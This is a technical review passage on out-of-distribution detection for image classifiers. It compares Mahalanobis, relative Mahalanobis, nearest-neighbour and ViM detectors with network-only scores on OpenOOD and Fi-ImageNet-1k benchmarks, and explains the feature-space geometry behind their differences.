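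Even the features of a ViT-B/16 do not exactly fit the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariance matrices of all 1,000 ImageNet classes on that backbone and found that they differed more than sampling noise could explain. Some classes varied more than average in most directions, and others varied less. A shared covariance matrix therefore makes images from widely spread classes look too unusual and images near tightly packed classes look too typical.

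The detector can still work when the assumptions fail, but it uses only the smallest class distance and ignores the information in the others. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) found that ID images on CIFAR networks tend to lie close to one class mean and far from all the others, while OOD images lie fairly far from every mean. They added the variance of the class distances to the score, which requires no further training statistics.

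Kim and Yoon's explanation assumes that all class means are equally far apart. For 1,000 classes, this requires at least 999 features, but ViT-B has only 768. They found a smaller difference in variance between ID and OOD images on that backbone.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance often misses near-OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to directions in feature space that do not help separate ID from OOD images, in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than ID images in the 120 directions with the greatest variance. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, but these still counted towards the total.

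Suppose 500 directions carry no useful information. If the features are Gaussian, each of these directions adds 1 on average to an ID image's squared distance, and together they add about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. An OOD image whose squared distance is only 20 higher in the useful directions is then hard to tell apart from an ID image.

Ren and colleagues remove this noise by fitting one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their labels. This gives an overall mean μ₀, an overall covariance matrix *V*₀ and a background distance *D*₀. The relative score subtracts the background distance from each class distance:

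*S*(*x*) = −minⱼ (*Dⱼ* − *D*₀)

The overall covariance equals the shared within-class covariance plus the spread of the class means. The two Gaussians are therefore the same in directions where the class means coincide, so their contributions to the score cancel. On the CIFAR-100 network, this raised AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution from 75.0% to 81.1%.

The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. In the earlier example, the overall mean is (5, 2), and the overall variances are 13 and 0.25. The table shows how the measures score three images. Higher softmax probabilities and lower distances mean an image is more ID-like.

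| Features | Softmax maximum | Squared distance to nearest class | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), at a class mean | 0.989 | 0 | −0.69 |
| (5, 2), between the classes | 0.500 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| (2, 5), extreme second feature | 0.989 | 36 | −0.69 |

The relative distance flags the image between the two classes but gives the extreme image a typical score. An unusual second feature raises the class distance and the background distance by the same amount, so their difference stays the same.

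Apart from a constant and a factor of two, the relative score is the logarithm of the ratio between the density of the best-fitting class and the density of the training features as a whole. Linderman and colleagues showed that the score closely tracks the log-odds that an image belongs to a known class, under a statistical model that always leaves some probability for an unseen class. The result requires a shared covariance, many training images in each class, and class means that are far apart compared with the spread within each class.

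Like the ordinary distance, the relative version needs labels. It adds one mean and one covariance matrix and has no settings to tune. Its advantage depends on the network. For a ViT-B/16 that had not been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance did slightly better, at 94.4% compared with 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had left few uninformative directions to correct for.

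### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector keeps individual training features instead of describing them with a distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed one after a statistical test rejected the Gaussian assumption for the features of each class. Their detector works as follows:

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length, so that every vector has a length of 1, and store the results.
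2. Rescale the test image's features in the same way and measure the distance to every stored vector.
3. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the *k*th one, *r*ₖ. The score is *S*(*x*) = −*r*ₖ.

If the four smallest distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, then *k* = 3 gives a score of −0.7. With *k* = 1, the score is −0.2, and a single odd training image could make an unfamiliar image look familiar.

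For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the score depends only on direction. Sun and colleagues found that ID features were longer than OOD features on their ImageNet network, which could place two ID images far apart even when their features pointed in similar directions. In their test on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, rescaling features to length 1 reduced FPR@95 by 61 percentage points.

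The distance also estimates density. A sphere of radius *r*ₖ around the test image contains *k* of the stored vectors, so a small radius means training images are dense in that region. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on *r*ₖ matches the best possible decision rule based on the estimated density, provided that OOD images are spread evenly over the regions where ID images are rare. Real OOD images may cluster, so the proof does not guarantee good results on a particular dataset.

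The detector needs no labels and assumes nothing about the shape of a class. However, it applies one threshold to all classes, so images from a widely spread class are more likely to be flagged. Images from a class with fewer than *k* training images can also look unfamiliar, because their *k*th neighbour must belong to another class.

Making fewer assumptions does not always improve detection. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had a lower average FPR@95 than Mahalanobis over five OOD datasets (29.2% against 37.9%), but a much higher FPR@95 on house numbers (28.0% against 9.2%).

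### ViM

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training set. Wang and colleagues designed it to recover information that the last layer discards. ResNet-50's last layer maps 2,048 features to 1,000 ImageNet logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit.

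The detector first moves the origin of feature space to

*o* = −*W*⁺*b*

where *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the last layer's weight matrix. This choice makes the logits equal to *W*(*z* − *o*), with no separate bias. If a network has more classes than features, the equality is generally only approximate.

Next, the detector finds the principal subspace, the set of directions that captures most of the training features. To do this, Wang and colleagues put the shifted features of 200,000 random training images into the rows of a matrix *X* and computed the eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X*. The *D* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, with *D* = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and *D* = 512 for the others.

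The residual is the part of *z* − *o* outside this subspace. If the columns of *R* are the remaining eigenvectors, then

residual = *RR*ᵀ(*z* − *o*)

A long residual means that the features point in directions that were rare in training. ViM converts its length, ‖residual‖, into an extra logit for an imaginary OOD class. The scaling constant α puts this virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones:

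α = (mean largest logit on training images) / (mean residual length on training images)

ℓ₀ = α ‖residual‖

The last step applies the softmax to the real logits and the virtual logit together. The probability of the imaginary class is the OOD score:

ViM(*x*) = exp(ℓ₀) / (exp(ℓ₀) + Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ))

Unlike the other scores in this section, a high value means that the image is more likely to be OOD.

Suppose the training images have a mean largest logit of 10 and a mean residual length of 2, so α = 5. One test image has a top logit of 11 and a residual of 1.5, and another has a top logit of 9 and a residual of 4. Ignoring the other logits gives these results:

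| Top logit | Residual length | Virtual logit | OOD probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 4 | 20 | Nearly 1 |

The top logits differ by 2, while the virtual logits differ by 12.5, so most of the difference between the images comes from the residual.

The OOD probability is not a calibrated estimate of the chance that an image is OOD. In the example, an image with the average top logit of 10 and the average residual of 2 has a virtual logit of 10. Its OOD probability is therefore 0.5, even though it is typical of the training set. For this reason, the threshold has to be set using ID images, as with other detectors.

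ViM ranks images in the same order as a simpler expression:

α ‖residual‖ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

This is the scaled residual minus the energy score. On BiT, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 78.5% for energy, 84.1% for the residual and 90.9% for ViM, which combines the two. They also tried larger and smaller values of α and found that the original was about the best overall.

ViM needs training images but no labels. It assumes that ID features lie close to a linear subspace and OOD features tend to lie farther from it. A feature's residual is its component outside that subspace. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains from ViM when OOD images had short residuals. On BiT, the average residual length was 4.65 for iNaturalist and 8.16 for Textures, a collection of photographs of surface patterns. ViM's AUROC was 89.3% on iNaturalist and 98.9% on Textures.

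Other detectors also combine logits with a comparison to the training features. NNGuide (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023, *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*) multiplies an image's energy score by the average cosine similarity between its features and the nearest training features, giving more weight to training images with high energy scores. *CADRef* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average features of the predicted class from the image's features, splits the differences by whether their signs match those of the class's weights, and rescales them using the logits. According to *GAFD-CC* (2025), CADRef can miss OOD images with overconfident predictions because it uses the weights of only one class.

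### What the developer has to keep

Kim and colleagues describe all these detectors as requiring access to the training dataset, but the detectors need it only once, during fitting. A developer runs the training images through the trained network, then computes and saves the statistics. After that, scoring a new image requires only the network and the saved statistics.

A sample of the training set may be enough. Wang and colleagues estimated the statistics for ViM and Mahalanobis from 200,000 random ImageNet images. *WDiscOOD* (2023) used the same number of images for Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, and reduced *k* in proportion from the usual 1,000 for the full training set, which gives about 156.

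The table shows what each detector stores for a 2,048-feature network trained on ImageNet, at four bytes per number. It excludes the network itself, which every detector needs.

| Detector | Labels needed | Stored statistics | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix | 25 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance matrix | 42 MB |
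| Nearest neighbours, all images | No | 1.28 million feature vectors | 10.5 GB |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of images | No | 12,800 feature vectors | 105 MB |
| ViM | No | 1,000 principal directions and α | 8 MB |

The Mahalanobis file holds about 8 MB of class means and a covariance matrix of about 17 MB, and it does not grow with the number of training images. The nearest-neighbour file does grow, but a small sample of the images can work about as well as the full set. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR@95 of 54.7% with all the training images and *k* = 1,000, and 54.3% with 1% of them and *k* = 10. Using the full set increased the time per image from about 7 to 10 milliseconds.

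A developer can therefore ship a detector without any training images. For example, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vim*, from the pytorch-ood library of OOD detectors, implements ViM with the last layer's weights and biases, the new origin, the principal subspace and α, none of which is a training image.

The developer can add a class without returning to the old images, as long as the network's features stay the same. Lee and colleagues compute a mean and covariance matrix from the new class's images, then replace the shared covariance with a weighted average of the old and new matrices. With *C* existing classes, the old matrix gets a weight of *C*/(*C* + 1) and the new one 1/(*C* + 1).

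## Measuring the difference on near and far benchmarks

A fair comparison of the two kinds of detector must use the same networks and test images for both. Zhang and colleagues did this in OpenOOD v1.5 with twenty post-hoc detectors on four benchmarks. Each benchmark has one ID dataset, a network trained on it, and two groups of OOD datasets.

| ID dataset | Network | Near-OOD datasets | Far-OOD datasets |
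|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

In the CIFAR benchmarks, the far images are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). Tiny ImageNet, like the two CIFAR datasets, shows everyday objects. ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of them. In the ImageNet benchmarks, SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. OpenImage-O comes from Open Images, a general collection of photographs.

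Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They trained three networks for each of the three smaller benchmarks and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used one ready-made ResNet-50. The score for a group is the unweighted average over its datasets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite having far fewer images.

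### What "far" means in these benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets for CIFAR into near and far by content. They decided that ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too varied to separate near from far content clearly, so they grouped the OOD datasets for ImageNet by how well detectors performed on them. A dataset therefore counts as far in the ImageNet benchmarks partly because existing detectors perform well on it.

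This makes some claims circular. The far ImageNet datasets are called far because detectors score high on them, so those scores can't show that distant images are easier to detect. Comparing two detectors is safer, since both could do equally well on easy images. But a dataset on which statistics-based detectors do unusually well is more likely to be placed in the far group, where it then counts as evidence that training statistics help on far images. The CIFAR benchmarks avoid this problem.

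Difficulty also depends on the network. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large transformer. The lowest FPR@95 of any detector was 21.2% on Textures and 16.9% on NINCO, so Textures was harder even though it is the "far" dataset.

Part of the reason is that Textures contains objects from ImageNet classes, and the benchmark counts an error when a detector correctly accepts an image of one. The NINCO paper describes a check of 400 images from each of several popular OOD datasets, which removed every image containing an ImageNet object. This left 288 images from Textures and only 208 from SSB-hard. On the 288 Textures images, the best FPR@95 for EVA02-L was 9.7%. If the mislabelled images score like ordinary ID images, they pull every detector's AUROC towards 50%, which shrinks the differences between detectors on SSB-hard but doesn't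 reverse them.

The near and far groups differ in more than their classes. Every near group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images, an older collection. Far images often differ from the ID images in low-level appearance as well as subject, so a detector can score well on them by reacting to appearance alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested how detectors respond to changes in appearance by adding unusual ID images to the ImageNet-1K test: corrupted photographs, drawings and other renderings of the known classes, and photographs from a newer sample. A good detector should accept all of these, but detectors that use training data and those that don't can both mistake a change of style for a new class. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD and from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD.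 The AUROC of SHE, which compares features with stored patterns from the training data, fell from 90.9% to 83.0% on far-OOD and from 73.8% to 61.2% on near-OOD.

### ViM against maximum softmax probability

The next table compares ViM, which uses training statistics, with maximum softmax probability, which needs only the network. The figures are AUROC percentages from OpenOOD v1.5, and each difference is ViM minus softmax. The figures date from 2023–24, and a lot of later work uses them as a reference point.

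| ID dataset | Softmax, near | ViM, near | Difference, near | Softmax, far | ViM, far | Difference, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 88.68 | +0.65 | 90.73 | 93.48 | +2.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 74.98 | −5.29 | 77.76 | 81.70 | +3.94 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 78.68 | −4.66 | 90.13 | 91.26 | +1.13 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 72.08 | −3.94 | 85.23 | 92.68 | +7.45 |

ViM does better than softmax on far-OOD in all four benchmarks. On near-OOD it leads only on CIFAR-10, by 0.65 points. Each detector's score there varied by about 0.3 points between training runs. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, softmax's lead on near-OOD is larger than ViM's lead on far-OOD.

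The better choice therefore depends on what share of the OOD images a user expects to be far. The AUROC for a mixture of near and far images is the weighted average of the two AUROCs, so the break-even share follows from the table. On CIFAR-100, ViM has the higher overall AUROC only if far images make up more than 57% of the OOD images. The break-even share is about 80% on ImageNet-200 and 35% on ImageNet-1K.

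Softmax, energy and the largest logit also score lower on far-OOD than on near-OOD in the CIFAR-100 benchmark. A classifier can make confident predictions on images of house numbers even when they look nothing like the training images. Some of ViM's far-OOD advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from this weakness in the logits.

Other statistics-based detectors follow the pattern less consistently. Each cell below gives the detector's AUROC minus that of softmax, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD.

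| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | +0.65, +2.75 | −5.29, +3.94 | −4.66, +1.13 | −3.94, +7.45 |
| Nearest neighbours | +2.61, +2.23 | −0.09, +4.64 | −1.77, +3.03 | −4.92, +4.95 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | +1.77, +1.47 | −0.12, +5.16 | −0.77, −2.07 | +0.97, +1.15 |
| Mahalanobis | −3.83, −1.01 | −21.58, −8.37 | −21.41, −15.41 | −20.58, −10.98 |

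The far-OOD figure is higher than the near-OOD one in 13 of the 16 cells. The exceptions are nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 and relative Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. Ordinary Mahalanobis performs worse than softmax in every comparison, although the gap is smaller on far-OOD, so having training statistics does not guarantee a better detector, even on distant images.

### Changing the opponent

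Maximum softmax probability is easy to beat, so energy is a more informative baseline for ViM. The gap between ViM and energy shows what the residual adds. On ImageNet-1K, ViM's far-OOD advantage is 7.45 points over softmax but only 3.21 over energy. Since energy uses no training data, more than half of ViM's advantage over softmax is available without any.

Activation shaping reverses the result on ImageNet-1K. Xu and colleagues report that SCALE has an AUROC of 96.53% on far-OOD and 81.36% on near-OOD with ResNet-50, compared with 92.68% and 72.08% for ViM. Their results are comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues because they followed the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol and their softmax figures match exactly. ReAct, which needs only one number from the training data, also beats ViM on this network, with 93.67% on far-OOD and 77.38% on near-OOD.

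The table gives ViM's AUROC minus that of each network-only opponent, again with near-OOD first.

| Opponent | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | +0.65, +2.75 | −5.29, +3.94 | −4.66, +1.13 | −3.94, +7.45 |
| Energy | +1.10, +2.27 | −5.93, +1.93 | −3.82, +0.40 | −3.81, +3.21 |
| ASH | +13.41, +14.99 | −3.22, +1.12 | −3.70, −2.64 | −6.09, −3.06 |
| SCALE | – | – | – | −9.28, −3.85 |

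In far-OOD detection, ViM scores 15 points higher than ASH on CIFAR-10 but 3 points lower on ImageNet-1K. Changing either the detectors or the benchmark can reverse the result, so a claim that training data helps on distant images is incomplete without both.

In every cell, ViM does better against its opponent on far-OOD than on near-OOD. Some of this comes from the ceiling on AUROC, since two detectors that both score above 90% must be within 10 points of each other. The error rate, one minus the AUROC, is the share of pairs of one ID and one OOD image in which the OOD image gets the more ID-like score. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD error rate is 27.9% for ViM and 18.6% for SCALE, so ViM makes 1.5 times as many errors. On far-OOD the rates are 7.3% and 3.5%, and ViM makes 2.1 times as many, so by this measure SCALE's lead grows on distant images. Compared with energy, ViM makes more errors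 on near-OOD but fewer on far-OOD, and the ceiling cannot explain that reversal.

Xu and colleagues also report an AUROC of 97.27% for SCALE on CIFAR-10, but this figure is not comparable with the others because they used a different backbone, DenseNet-101, and six OOD datasets without a near-OOD group. Zhang and colleagues left one of the six, LSUN-Resize, out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial.

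### The far average, dataset by dataset

The far-OOD average combines datasets on which ViM's results differ greatly. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method based on the order in which a network ranks its classes, and its supplement reprints the OpenOOD results for each dataset. The supplement labels the ImageNet-200 results "TinyImageNet", but the averages match those that Zhang and colleagues published for ImageNet-200.

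| Far-OOD dataset (ID: ImageNet-200) | Softmax FPR@95 | ViM FPR@95 | Reduction with ViM | AUROC, ViM minus softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 26.5% | 27.3% | −0.9 | −1.84 |
| Textures | 44.6% | 20.4% | +24.2 | +6.25 |
| OpenImage-O | 35.2% | 33.9% | +1.4 | −1.04 |

ViM reduces the average FPR@95 by 8.2 points, and about 98% of that reduction comes from Textures. Without Textures, ViM's average far-OOD AUROC would also drop from 1.1 points above that of softmax to 1.4 points below it. The AUROC comparison is more reliable because it is unclear which version of FPR@95 OpenOOD uses.

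Nearest neighbours shows a milder form of the same imbalance. Its AUROC is higher than that of softmax by 1.2 points on iNaturalist, 6.9 on Textures and 0.9 on OpenImage-O. Good performance on Textures does not always require training data. ASH, which uses none, has about the same AUROC there as ViM, which does use it (94.8% against 94.6%), although ASH's FPR@95 is about five points higher.

The CIFAR benchmarks have a wider range of far images. The next table shows ViM's AUROC minus that of softmax on each dataset.

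| Far-OOD dataset | ID: CIFAR-10 | ID: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | +2.13 | +5.81 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | +3.04 | +4.72 |
| Textures (surface patterns) | +5.26 | +8.59 |
| Places365 (scenes) | +0.57 | −3.37 |

ViM again gains most on Textures, but here the digits and house numbers also raise its average gain. Without Textures, the average gain would still be 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. The SVHN figure for CIFAR-100 is uncertain because ViM's AUROC there had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across the three training runs.

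Places365 is far-OOD by content, yet ViM gains almost nothing over softmax on it with CIFAR-10 and does worse than softmax with CIFAR-100. The same holds for the plants in iNaturalist with ImageNet-200. A new subject alone does not seem to be enough for a large gain. ViM's large gains are on patterns and digits, which also look different from ordinary photographs.

Zhang and colleagues' paper gives only group averages for ImageNet-1K, where ViM's far-OOD advantage is largest, so it does not show how the gain divides among the three datasets. An average gain of 7.45 points means a total of 22.35 points. Textures could supply all of it only if softmax's AUROC on Textures were 77.65% or lower, since ViM's cannot exceed 100%. The original ViM results on BiT suggest that Textures contributes heavily, because ViM's AUROC was much higher on Textures than on iNaturalist.

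### Fi-ImageNet-1k, a harder near-OOD test

All the OpenOOD figures above come from ResNets. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested newer networks, on a near-OOD dataset taken from the ImageNet validation set. Its images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector has little difference in source or style to use. Human checkers had once accepted each image as an example of an ImageNet class, so the images tend to look like those classes.

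The dataset began with ReImageNet, a project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images. It left 2,597 of them without an ImageNet class, marking 474 as belonging to no class and 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues then had annotators examine each of these images using five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, an AI model that could name any object
- the results of a reverse image search
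- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model judged most similar
- a list of classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators independently judged each image to be OOD, ID or ambiguous. When they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed. To call an image OOD, the annotators had to name what it showed and find no ImageNet object anywhere in it. One image they called OOD showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

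The process produced 655 OOD images from 522 classes. Another 962 images contained an ImageNet object, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as outside ImageNet, the annotators confirmed only 205 as OOD. In 358 of the 655 final images, the object is closely related to the original label, such as a different breed of dog.

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight supervised networks. Six are network-only: maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, energy, GEN, ASH and SCALE. The other 15 use ID data in some form. The table shows the lowest FPR@95 in each family and the AUROC of softmax and ViM. Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to the same length before applying Mahalanobis, and NAC compares activations with the range seen in training.

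| Network | Best network-only FPR@95 | Best statistics-based FPR@95 | Softmax AUROC | ViM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% (softmax) | 80.2% (relative Mahalanobis++) | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 73.4% (energy) | 73.3% (NAC) | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 70.8% (energy) | 69.2% (relative Mahalanobis++) | 73.7% | 76.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.8% (SCALE) | 69.0% (Mahalanobis++) | 75.5% | 79.5% |
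| DINOv2-g | 71.1% (energy) | 68.7% (ViM) | 75.7% | 77.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 69.9% (energy) | 67.8% (relative Mahalanobis++) | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L | 67.0% (GEN) | 65.0% (Mahalanobis++) | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| DINOv3-7B | 70.8% (energy) | 64.4% (relative Mahalanobis++) | 75.3% | 79.4% |

The best FPR@95 for any supervised network is 64.4%, so the detector accepts nearly two-thirds of the OOD images. The best detector on EVA02-L has an FPR@95 of 65.0% on this dataset and 16.9% on NINCO.

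A statistics-based detector has the lowest FPR@95 on all eight networks, and on six of them it is a version of Mahalanobis++. This differs from the near-OOD results of 2023–24, where ViM and nearest neighbours did worse than softmax on most benchmarks. ViM's AUROC is now higher than softmax's on every network except ResNet-50. The near-OOD disadvantage of detectors that use training data, as seen in the OpenOOD table, therefore depends on the network and on which statistics the detector uses.

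The lead in FPR@95 is small, however. It is between 0.1 and 2.4 points on six networks and reaches 5.6 on ResNet-50 and 6.4 on DINOv3-7B. With 655 images, an FPR@95 of 64.4% has a standard error of

√(0.644 × 0.356 / 655) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 points either way. Detectors tested on the same images share some of this error, so a difference between two of them can be more certain than the interval suggests. But the table also picks the best of 15 statistics-based detectors and the best of only six network-only ones, which favours the larger group.

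On several networks, the lead of statistics-based detectors is clearer in AUROC than in FPR@95. On ConvNeXtV2-L, the best statistics-based detector reaches an AUROC of 83.1% and the best network-only detector 75.1%, although their FPR@95 values differ by only 2.1 points. On DINOv2-g, however, the network-only score GEN has the highest AUROC, 77.5%, just ahead of ViM.

Rozumnyi and colleagues reached lower error rates with vision-language models such as CLIP, which need no ImageNet training images. When the models used only the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best FPR@95 was 71.8%. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 list 20 similar classes for each ImageNet class, and the detector flagged images that matched these extra names better than the ImageNet names. This lowered the average FPR@95 over eight models from 77.8% to 58.6%, and the best model reached 51.3%. When they instead supplied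 the true names of the 522 OOD classes, the average fell to 13.8%. No real detector would have those names in advance, but the result shows that the models' features can separate most of these images from the ImageNet classes.

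## Why training statistics help most on distant images, and where they fail

In most of the OpenOOD comparisons, training statistics helped more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. Geometry explains much of this difference. Training statistics can reveal changes in the features that don't affect the logits, especially when the changes are large. The same geometry shows how a detector can mistake a completely black image for an in-distribution one.

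### Changes that leave the logits unchanged

Let *v* be a vector that the last layer's weight matrix maps to zero, so that *Wv* = 0. Adding *v* to the features gives

*W*(*z* + *v*) + *b* = *Wz* + *Wv* + *b* = *Wz* + *b*

The logits stay the same however long *v* is, and so does every score that depends only on them.

The number of independent directions with this property is the number of features minus the rank of *W*, and the rank can't exceed the number of classes. This gives a minimum for each network:

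| Network | Features | Classes | Directions with no effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | At least 502 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | 512 | 100 | At least 412 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | At least 1,048 |
| ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet | 1,024 | 1,000 | At least 24 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | Possibly none |

Such a direction is useful to a detector only if the training features vary little along it and OOD images differ from ID images along it. If the training features varied widely, a large value there would be normal. The weight matrix doesn't show whether either condition holds. Training statistics show whether the first does, but checking the second requires a test on OOD images.

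On ViT-B/16, every change to the features may alter at least one logit, so training statistics must help in another way. A score such as energy reduces all 1,000 logits to one number. When the features change by a small vector *v*, the energy score changes by about

Σⱼ *p*ⱼ (*w*ⱼ · *v*)

where *p*ⱼ is the softmax probability of class *j* and *w*ⱼ is its row of *W*. The sum is zero for every *v* at right angles to a single vector, the average of the rows weighted by probability. A small change in any of the other 767 directions therefore has almost no effect on the energy score. The covariance matrix shows which of those directions barely vary in training, so that even a small change along them is unusual.

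The number of feature directions that have no effect on the logits does not predict which detector will do better. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 18 detectors on several ImageNet backbones. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis had a far-OOD AUROC of 92.7%, compared with 79.0% for energy. On ResNet-50, which has at least 1,048 such directions, Mahalanobis reached only 74.1% and energy 89.5%. Mahalanobis++ reached 95.1% on the same network, so the features did contain the evidence needed to detect distant images, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance used it poorly.

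### A constructed example

This example uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A network has three features and two classes. Its logits are the first two features, so the third has no effect on them. The class means are (5, 1, 0) and (1, 5, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.04.

| Image | Features | Energy score | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
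|---|---|---|---|
| ID, at a class mean | (5, 1, 0) | 5.02 | 0 |
| Far-OOD | (5, 1, 4) | 5.02 | 400 |
| Near-OOD | (3, 2.5, 0) | 3.47 | 6.25 |

The ID image and the far-OOD image have the same logits, so no score based on logits can separate them. The distance separates them easily because the third feature has a standard deviation of only 0.2 in training. The far-OOD image's value of 4 is 20 standard deviations from the mean, which adds 4²/0.04 = 400 to the squared distance.

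The near-OOD image lies between the two classes. It is 2 units from the closer class mean in the first feature and 1.5 in the second, so its squared distance is 2² + 1.5² = 6.25. If the ID features are Gaussian, about 95% of ID images have a higher energy score than this image, and about 90% have a smaller distance. With only three features, both scores detect it fairly well.

### The effect of thousands of features

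Suppose every image has another 2,045 features, for a total of 2,048, as in ResNet-50. These extra features don't affect the logits and vary in the same way for ID and OOD images. The energy scores don't change, but ID distances now average 2,048, or 1 per feature, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 2,048) = 64.

Suppose the distances of OOD images have the same spread but are higher by *s* on average. With *d* features, the AUROC is then about

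Φ(*s* / (2√*d*))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For 2,048 features, 2√*d* is 90.5. A shift of 400 gives Φ(4.4), or practically 100%. A shift of 6.25 gives Φ(0.07), or 53%, which is close to guessing. Even 53% is slightly generous, because an ID image's first three features also add about 3 to its distance.

Energy, which uses only the network, still ranks about 95% of ID images above the near-OOD image because the extra features don't affect the logits. On the far-OOD image, it does no better than guessing.

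With 2,048 features, an AUROC of 90% requires a shift of about 116. Many small deviations can add up to a shift this large. Suppose an OOD image is off by half a standard deviation in each of 1,048 directions. Each direction adds 0.25 to the expected distance, so the total shift is 262 and the AUROC is above 99%, even though no single feature looks unusual. An image that differs from the training set in many small ways can be very easy to detect because the shift grows in proportion to the number of affected directions, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of features.

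Ren and colleagues explained the weak near-OOD results of Mahalanobis distance in the same way and tested this on simulated data. Their ID and OOD groups differed in the mean of only one feature. The ordinary distance had an AUROC of 83.1%, and their relative distance had 100%.

In the constructed example, the near-OOD image has a relative distance of 6.11, higher than about 99% of ID images, however many uninformative features there are. But the far-OOD image has a relative distance of −0.89, the same as the ID image at the class mean. The third feature does not separate the two classes, so the subtraction cancels it along with the noise. This fits the results on ImageNet-1K, where relative Mahalanobis improves only slightly on softmax for far-OOD images.

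The Mahalanobis distance can get worse at detection as a network gets better at classification. Ren and colleagues tracked a genetic-sequence classifier during training. Between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. As accuracy rose, the relative distance improved and then levelled off.

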